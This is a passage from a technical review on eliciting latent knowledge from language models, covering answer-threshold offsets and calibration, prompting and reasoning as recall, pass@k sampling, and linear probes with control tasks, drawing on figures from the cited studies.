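If the threshold is the main problem, accuracy should vary with the offset across prompts while the AUC stays roughly constant. Villuri and colleagues tested this on the three Qwen models, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. Of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, 90 used meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, and 30 used arbitrary letters.

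Across the 90, accuracy fell as the offset grew in either direction, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance for every model. This follows partly from the definitions, since a model whose margins are nearly all positive must answer YES nearly every time. It is more informative that, within each model, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. A fitted threshold removed most of the variation in accuracy between prompts, cutting the standard deviation from 10.7 points to 2.2 for Qwen3-4B.

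A threshold fitted on one prompt does not work equally well on all others. When Villuri and colleagues applied such a threshold to another phrasing, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two offsets were similar, and 63% to 75% if they were two standard deviations apart. The offset can also favour "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean towards "no" whether that answer means agreeing or disagreeing. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), the best cut-off for the probability of "yes" was below 0.5 for six of nine model-dataset pairs, and 0.13 or lower on the HotpotQA dataset.

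Adding worked examples to the prompt also moves the offset. Villuri and colleagues measured the margins of Qwen3-0.6B on the same 1,120 items with and without four examples, which came from two structures that they left out of the test. The examples moved the offset from +4.64 to +0.01 standard deviations and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.9%, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Accuracy rose mostly because the model stopped answering YES to everything, rather than because it learned to check a proof. The examples also reordered the items, since the two sets of margins had a rank correlation of 0.79, but this had little net effect on the AUC. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

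Instruction tuning did not create the offset. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had one of +2.6 standard deviations, with an AUC of 0.91. The offset in the base version of Qwen3-4B was close to zero, at −0.2.

### A task on which the check finds almost nothing

A useful check should also be negative when a model has not worked out the answer. Villuri and colleagues built a maze task for this purpose. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left, then two up, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is right. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500.

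Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, even though the probe had 1,600 items to work with. Neither contains much information, so fitting a threshold would be pointless. The model is probably too small to keep track of that many moves without writing them down.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap is wider than on the logic problems, so the readout seems to miss some information, but there is little to recover. The larger Qwen3-1.7B did have a threshold problem on the maze task. It answered 52.5% of items correctly, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and fitting a threshold raised accuracy to 70.9%.

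### Earlier corrections for label bias

Shifting a classifier's threshold is an old idea, and researchers applied it to prompted language models well before anyone compared it with probes. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied GPT-3 and GPT-2 on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. With four examples in the prompt, reordering them could move the accuracy of a small GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to GPT-3's biases towards answers that were frequent among the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and answers that are common in text. These biases usually just shifted the output probabilities. For one prompt, raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%.

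Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without labelled data by replacing the review with "N/A". In one example, GPT-3 gave this empty input a 61.8% probability of being positive, when a neutral answer would be 50%. They then divided each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. In this example, that subtracts log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from every item's margin. The correction, called contextual calibration, raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

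The same method raised Qwen3-0.6B only to 55.9% on the logic problems. Estimates from different placeholders varied by two standard deviations, and Villuri and colleagues concluded that the offset depends on having real content in the prompt. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed estimating the bias from a batch of real inputs instead. The median rule that gave 81.0% works in much the same way.

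In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested a version that uses labels on 12 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They average each option's log-probability over a small balanced set of questions, then subtract that average from the option's score on new questions. About 100 questions were enough for a stable correction. On yes/no questions about short stories, the correction raised Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 70.8% for contextual calibration and 85.5% for batch calibration. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points. On four-option exam questions, the two models gained almost nothing because they had little bias to remove.

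These corrections rarely transfer. Bhatt and Ivanova count a transfer as successful if it keeps at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. By that measure, 10% of transfers to another prompt succeeded, as did 10% to another model and 22% to another dataset. In practice, the correction has to be estimated separately for each combination of prompt, model and dataset.

### Failures that a threshold cannot repair

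A threshold shifts all margins by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. When Villuri and colleagues had models answer "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not, the larger models' margins reversed. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, meaning invalid conclusions almost always scored higher than valid ones. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

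An AUC of 0.03 requires nearly as much information about the right answer as an AUC of 0.97. The fault is probably in what *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding, the step from identifying the right option to producing its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds that models first select an option and only later attach it to a letter, so a model can select the right option and still produce the wrong letter. Swapping the two answers would correct Qwen3-4B's margins, but discovering that they are reversed requires some labelled items. Using YES and NO instead of letters avoids the problem.

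Margins can also reverse when the labels are meaningful. Laubrock asked six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. On newspaper texts, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d' as low as −1.30, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.18. On the same plain prompt, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on chat messages but +0.68 on textbook summaries, so swapping its answers would help on the chats but hurt on the summaries. In the chats, most post-trained models treated features such as long words as signs of AI writing when they were not.

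Free-form replies can lack a clear answer even when the margins are good. Of the 8B model's 1,200 replies to the logic problems, 113 contained neither YES nor NO. Among the rest, 93.7% were right, close to the forced-choice result. When a reply contains neither word, reading the margin still recovers an answer, but it may not be the one the model would have written. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores often misrepresent the text answers of instruction-tuned models, particularly when a model is likely to refuse. Improved margins therefore need checking against actual replies before anyone claims that the model answers better.

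### Natural tasks and larger models

The preprint's logic and maze problems are synthetic and in English, and its models have at most 8 billion parameters, so its conclusion that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores may not hold for other tasks, other languages or larger models.

Reading the probability of YES instead of the bare verdict also made a large difference on Gulati and Wunder's maths problems. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised the AUC from 0.582 to 0.873, slightly above the 0.858 of a probe trained on the same judging prompt. Comparing the probe only with the verdict would have made the probe look far more useful than it was. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, however, the probe's AUC was 0.03 to 0.17 higher than that of the YES probability. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B on harder problems (0.865 against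 0.696), so for that model the YES probability is a poor substitute for a probe.

The results on Laubrock's German texts fit the threshold account even less well. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, much as Qwen3-0.6B did. But here the margins also ranked the texts poorly, while probes separated them well. The models' outputs therefore seem to miss information that the probes detect. It is less clear that the models had computed an answer about authorship, because classifiers using only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better.

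Larger models can also favour one answer, at least when they reply without reasoning first. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "must". They scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on YES items and NO items, and only nine models scored above 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES almost every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards NO, with accuracies 25 and 34 points lower on YES items than on NO items. Hasan and colleagues recorded only the answers, not their probabilities, so it is unknown whether a fitted threshold would correct these models.

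## Prompting with instructions, examples and reasoning

Unlike fitting a threshold, changing the prompt doesn't require output scores or a short list of possible answers, so it also works on closed models and on open-ended questions, such as how many letters a row contains. Roughly in order of increasing computation, a researcher can reword the question or add an instruction, add worked examples, let the model reason before it answers, or sample many answers.

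Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. If a prompted model starts giving the right answer, that answer came from what it learned in training, from something in the prompt, or from luck. A researcher has to rule out the prompt and luck before calling the answer latent.

### Rewording and instructions

Rewording a question can change which task the model treats it as, the form of the answer and, on yes/no questions, the threshold for answering yes. Because rewording adds almost no computation, it can bring out an answer that the model already computes in a single pass, but not one that needs more steps than the network's layers can carry out. The exception is a wording that leads the model to write out its steps. This effect may be part of why the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" helped Llama 3.

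How much the wording matters depends on the task and the model. On the yes/no logic problems, Villuri and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini stayed between 87% and 92% across 18 combinations of phrasing, labels and option order, while Qwen3-4B varied much more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact once in words close to the source text and once in more natural words. They found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Each comparison looked at the distribution of scores over all facts, so the answers to individual questions may still have changed.

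Reversing a question affected recall more than rephrasing it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when the question followed the direction of the source text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, but 74% when the question was reversed, such as which band played its first gig at that club. When the models could choose from a list of answers, the reversed questions were no harder.

### Facts from examples alone

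Worked examples can show the model both the task and the form of the answer, besides moving the threshold on yes/no questions. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, relied on this to drop the question altogether. Their prompt contains only pairs of a subject x and an answer y, followed by one more subject:

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

A user could ask for Einstein's birth year with the prompt "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer from the pairs that the numbers are birth years, then retrieve Einstein's from its weights, since the prompt does not contain it.

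Examples affect the answer more when the prompt doesn't include a question. Llama-2-7B gave the same birth year for one scientist whether the prompt "was born in" followed correct or wrong examples. When the prompt had only pairs of names and years, the model gave that year after four correct examples, but not after one, and not when most of the years were wrong. In-context learning researchers call the first effect "task recognition", because the examples only point to a task the model can already do, and the second "task learning", because the model has to work out the task from the examples.

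Wu and colleagues chose 50 examples after testing how accuracy on Nobel laureates' birth years levelled off as they added more. They also gave Mistral-7B a prompt with 200 pairs of names and birth years, and it assigned the later correct years an average probability of about 0.85. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people hardly changed the probabilities of the other answers, but giving 40 real laureates wrong years considerably lowered those of neighbouring answers. The examples therefore have to be correct, but a few that the model doesn't know do little harm.

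On 12 relations and four open models, this method extracted 61% of the facts, compared with 45% for prompts written by people and 32% for prompts mined automatically from text. When the models only had to rank 100 possible answers, the figures were 78%, 71% and 50%. The advantage over human-written prompts fell from 16 points to 7, which suggests that much of the original advantage came from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

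The number of examples also seems to matter more than whether the prompt states the question. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Wu and colleagues put written phrases between the subjects and answers while keeping the number of examples the same. The bare pairs did as well as the pairs with phrases, or slightly better in some models.

Wu and colleagues then applied the method to 49 open models. They found that chat versions almost always scored lower than their base models, and concluded that instruction tuning reduces the knowledge that can be extracted. Another possible reason for the lower scores is that chat models are worse at continuing a bare list. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) later formalized the set-up as a task for studying how models combine a relation inferred from the prompt with facts stored in their weights.

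### Leaks and lucky prompts

Examples of facts reveal less about other answers than examples of a procedure do. Feynman's birth year does not reveal Einstein's, whereas a single decoded word reveals part of a cipher's key. Still, a list of physicists born around 1900 narrows the range of plausible birth years. If many subjects share an answer, the examples may include it. A list of 50 British television programmes with their broadcasters will almost certainly include the BBC, and a model that copies the most frequent broadcaster will often be right.

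As a check, the researcher can leave out every example with the same answer as the test question, or replace the subject with an invented name and count how often the model still gives the answer marked correct.

A prompt's wording can also hint at the answer. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work on the positions people hold, in which the prompt "x is elected y" did better than "x has the position of y". The word "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents, so part of the improvement may not come from what the model knows about x.

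Trying many prompts and reporting the best score overfits to the test questions, even though no weights change. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is five points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average by chance. With 1,000 questions, it will score about 53%. Different prompts' scores on the same questions usually rise and fall together, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

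The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another. This corrects for a prompt that scored well by chance, but not for one whose wording leaks information about the answers, because "elected" would also help with politicians in the second set.

### Reasoning as a means of recall

Every token that a model writes before its answer gives it another pass through the network, and each pass can draw on the earlier ones. Reasoning can therefore let a model work out answers that it does not compute in a single pass. On the logic problems, reasoning made Qwen3-0.6B about as accurate as the linear probe trained on its hidden states.

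Reasoning also helps with simple facts, although it is less obvious why, since they require no steps. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared models with and without their usual reasoning on questions they had to answer from memory. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than a point on each. Adding "think step-by-step" for models that already reasoned raised scores by another 0.8 points on average.

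Calderon and colleagues tested whether the recovered facts had been in the model beforehand. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question, without reasoning. They counted a fact as encoded if the model got most of eight attempts right on either task. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction, without the passage.

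GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they knew only about two-thirds to three-quarters of them. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model needs to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four tests for knowledge. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. This suggests that reasoning helps models recall facts rather than guess them, although the facts that were not encoded may have been harder to infer.

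Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest, but this depends on how the gain is measured. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on encoded facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points on those from popular pages. But without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones, so the rare facts had more room for improvement. Reasoning recovered about 73% of the popular facts the model had missed and about 55% of the rare ones.

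### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. One is that the extra tokens help regardless of their content, because they give the model more computation. They tested this by replacing the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates.

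In a later analysis in the same paper, ordinary reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9%. If these figures are comparable, meaningless text provided most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

The other explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed those that repeated the question or stated its answer. They then gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over repeated attempts, and helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For instance, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the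 model answered incorrectly without reasoning but correctly when given its own list of the other kings.

The filter removed an answer only where a statement linked it to the question, so some lists may still have mentioned the right answer as one candidate among others. That would make the task closer to recognition than recall, but it would still be elicitation because the model wrote the lists itself.

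Recalled facts can also be wrong. When every fact that Gekhman and colleagues could check in the reasoning was correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions. With at least one false fact, this fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Across questions, each one-point increase in the rate of correct answers after correct facts came with an increase of only 0.84 to 0.86 points in the rate after false facts. They take this as evidence that false facts harm accuracy, but noise in the rate after correct facts would also lower this figure, especially as some questions had as few as ten attempts of each kind.

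Keeping only the attempts with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% and from 56.9% to 59.8%. The checker used web search, so these gains reflect knowledge from outside the model as well as elicitation.

### Sampling many answers

Sampling changes nothing in the model's computation before it starts to answer. It reveals answers that have some probability but are not the most likely. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

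pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 correct answers among 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%.

Gekhman and colleagues drew 100 answers per question with and without reasoning. If reasoning had only made fairly likely answers more likely, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k answers is correct) should have converged for the two modes as k grew. But the gap often widened, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. They conclude that reasoning brings out answers that are practically unreachable without it. Such answers may still be possible without reasoning, since an answer with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from 100 samples about 90% of the time.

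Luck is a bigger problem with pass@k than with ordinary accuracy. A program that guesses a count between 1 and 100 at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. On a yes/no question, a few random guesses are nearly certain to include the right answer. The measure is therefore informative only when there are many possible answers or when the researcher subtracts the score expected from random guessing.

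It also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer afterwards. Taking the most frequent answer doesn't help when the prior causes the error. For the row of 23 letters, the most frequent answer is likely to be "20".

### Examples in the prompt or in the training data

A researcher who has a set of examples can put them in the prompt or finetune on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same information, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. It used invented facts so that the model could not have learned them earlier.

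In one test, the training data named fictional celebrities and then described them, and the model had to pick the name that fitted a description. It was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt but almost never right after finetuning, although guessing among the four names would have given 25%. The finetuned model always preferred names that had occurred as targets in training, which the correct names had not. This shows that finetuning can suppress held-out answers, just as training a probe to count taught it never to answer "23".

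Prompting's advantage over finetuning was large on syllogisms but smaller on simple comparisons between made-up words. It nearly vanished when the model had to infer everything about a category from one statement about its parent category. Finetuning alone did better than chance on reversals when other training facts supported the reversed statement. Lampinen and colleagues also had the model draw inferences from the data in its prompt and added these to the training set. Finetuning on the larger set often did better than prompting. This result calls for caution when studying latent answers, because the added inferences put information into the training data that the original examples had only implied.

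Finetuning works better than prompting when there are many examples and the test items follow the same pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages whose strings follow a fixed grammar. They measured how well each model's probabilities separated new correct strings from strings with a single error. With about 500 examples, finetuning brought every model to an AUC above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average AUC ranged from 0.78 for Qwen models to 0.59 for Llama 3 models. Learning from the prompt was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols, and worst with tokens the model had rarely seen.

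When Ghosh and colleagues changed the rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. They attribute conflicting results in earlier work partly to unequal numbers of examples and to finetuning that stopped too early. They used full finetuning, so their results may not apply to LoRA.

Together, these results favour prompting when a test requires combining a modest number of stated facts in new ways, and finetuning when it requires applying the same pattern to more cases. If examples in the prompt fail on a task and LoRA succeeds, the model may still have had the ability before finetuning, because some models make poor use of examples.

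### What a failed prompt shows

A failed prompt shows that the model did not give the answer with that wording, amount of reasoning and number of samples. How strongly this indicates missing knowledge depends on the model. In the Wikipedia experiment, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters had failed to encode 85% of the facts, as measured by the experiment's test, so when it could not answer, the fact was usually missing. Most failures by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were on facts that the model could state when shown the original passage.

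Failures are also stronger evidence that a model lacks an answer when the prompts address different obstacles. Ten rewordings may all fail for the same reason. If the model also fails when given correct examples, when prompted to reason, and when it only has to recognise the answer in a list, there are fewer ways it could hold the answer without giving it. Even then, its hidden states may contain the answer in a form that none of these prompts brings into the output.

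## Training a linear probe and checking what it reads

When no prompt brings out an answer, researchers can still use a linear probe to look for it in the hidden states. Fitting the probe is easy, but finding out what a successful probe has read is harder. It may have learned the task from its training labels, or it may be using the ways wrong answers tend to look different from right ones.

### From labelled answers to a fitted probe

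A probe for latent answers usually judges a supplied answer. Both of its labels, correct and incorrect, occur in training whatever the answers are, so it avoids the problem of the probe that learned never to predict a held-out count. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pair each training question with a correct and an incorrect answer, and label the pairs.
2. Run the model on every pair, as if it had written the answer itself, and save the hidden state of one token at each layer.
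3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that penalises large weights.
4. Choose the layer and the strength of the penalty without using any test question.
5. Test the chosen probe on facts that do not occur in the training data.

The wrong answers in step 1 largely determine what the probe learns. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes two risks. If a researcher makes up the wrong answers, the model will usually assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to recognise likely answers instead of correct ones. If the researcher has the model answer each question once and labels the results, the correct answers come mostly from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to tell easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

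To reduce both risks, they used only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, and took that answer as the correct example. For the incorrect example, they sampled more answers to the same question at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, and picked a wrong answer at random. A probe could still use likelihood to tell the two answers apart, because the correct one is always the model's greedy output. They did not test whether this method works better than the alternatives.

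The labels also need care, because a correct answer may use a different name for a person or company than the reference answer does. In a check against human judgements, exact matching missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. Gekhman and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judge their test answers, and it missed almost none of the correct ones.

In step 3, the probe's score for a hidden state h is w·h + b, and training minimises

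Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y_i is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers often first rescale each number in h to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using only the training data. The penalty is meant to limit overfitting, which can be severe. In one of the tests in *Inside-Out*, a probe classified 99.9% of its training pairs correctly but only 64.0% of new ones, when guessing would give 50%. More data might not have helped much, since halving the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 had little effect on performance.

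For step 4, a researcher can set aside a development set or choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data. Villuri and colleagues used cross-validation for the logic problems. For Qwen3-0.6B, they chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds of training, and the AUC was within 0.001 of the figure without this precaution. The AUC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16, so several layers would have done about as well. With fewer test items or a less stable choice of layer, picking the best layer on the test set could inflate the result as much as picking the best of many prompts.

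Step 5 requires test questions that are new and don't rely on facts in the training data. If the training data contain the fact that one person is married to another, the probe could reuse it to answer a test question about the second person's spouse. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed such reversed pairs as well as repeated questions.

### Detecting errors across questions

The choice of token in step 2 can matter a lot. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in free text, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probes worked best on the last token of "Hartford". The table gives AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on pronouns that invite gender stereotypes (Winobias)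 and on maths problems.

| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from output probabilities | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the end of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe already reaches 0.76 on TriviaQA at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The state at that point may partly contain the coming answer, or it may just reflect how hard the question is for the model.

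Another result in the same study suggests that probes partly read uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern of replies. The probes were much better at identifying questions on which the model would give more than ten different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90) than questions on which it would give the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). A model that always counts 23 letters as "20" is making this kind of consistent error.

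The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others, counting a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUC of 0.3 became 0.7. Most results were above 0.5, but this rule made 0.5 the lowest possible score. When they subtracted the AUC of the best score they had computed from the model's output probabilities, little of the apparent transfer remained. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense.

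They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. The probes may also have learned clues specific to each dataset, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, a researcher needs training examples from the task the probe will judge.

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 30 replies to each question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model had no clear preference for the right answer. Ordinary decoding was bound to do badly on some of these groups, because they had sorted the questions by how often the model was right. But a probe that detects only the difficulty of a question could not choose between replies to it, so these gains are better evidence of latent answers than the AUCs in the table.

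### Ranking the answers to one question

*Inside-Out* makes the comparison between answers to a single question the definition of knowledge. For a question q, it takes every pair of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer a′, and a score S that says how good each answer is. The measure, called K, is the share of pairs in the right order:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs)

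Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the model also generates three wrong ones. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. If the wrong answer ranks higher in only one pair, K is 5/6, or about 0.83. K is an AUC for one question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot raise it. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

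A high K doesn't guarantee that the top answer is right. The ranking "correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct" has a right answer at the top but a K of only 3/6. The ranking "wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong" has a higher K, 4/6, even though its top answer is wrong. An appendix to *Inside-Out* gives these two values as 3/10 and 4/10, which doesn't fit the paper's own definition of K.

K depends on the score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external one. They tested one internal score, the output of a linear probe, against three external ones:

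- The probability that the model assigns to the answer when asked the question.
- The same probability adjusted for the answer's length.
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when shown it and asked to judge.

In one example, the question to Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The two correct and four wrong answers formed eight correct-wrong pairs. The answer's probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. But the probe's highest score was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer, including the correct ones.

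### Correct answers that the model never gives

The main experiment used about 1,700 questions for each of three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and usually unique. Each model answered each question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 more times by sampling. If the reference answer was not among these answers, which happened for 64% of questions on average, Gekhman and colleagues added it.

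The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score (0.70 against 0.50, for example, is a 40% gap). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5%.

P(True) was the best external score throughout, which is why Llama's gap is so small. The probe would have had a much larger advantage on Llama too if it had been compared only with the probability of the answer. The amount of "hidden" knowledge therefore depends partly on how well a model judges answers when asked.

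A threshold offset, like the one Villuri and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B, cannot explain these gaps by itself. K compares two answers to the same question, so a constant added to both margins cancels, even if the constant differs between questions. A bias that differs between answers to the same question, such as a preference for "BMW" because it is a common name, does not cancel. None of the three external scores subtracts how likely an answer is under the model without the question, so part of the gap could still be a prior that someone could correct from the outputs alone.

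For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer once the reference answer was added to the samples. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to assign the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases will be due to luck. A random ranking puts the added answer above k wrong ones with probability 1/(k + 1). If each question without a correct sample had ten different wrong answers, luck would account for about 5% of all questions; with 100, about 0.6%. Most of these questions probably had many different wrong answers, because they were hard and the models drew 1,000 samples.

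Gekhman and colleagues also let the probe choose the final answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method of choosing | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
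| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe's 12% relative gain is 2.5 percentage points, and choosing the most probable sample would already give 1.1 of those. Gemma, which has the widest gap in K, gained least. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the best external score, so it does not show that improving accuracy this way requires hidden states. The accuracy in the fifth row is not achievable in practice, because someone has to supply the right answer, but it suggests that these models lose more accuracy by failing to produce good candidates than the probe gains.

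### Control tasks and memorisation

A probe with enough weights and examples can learn a task that the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, which they called selectivity. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

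A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had computed. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights could also help, but dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, mostly did not.

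Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. With ELMo, the linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe used this to guess their parts of speech. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone may therefore favour the layer that makes memorising easiest.

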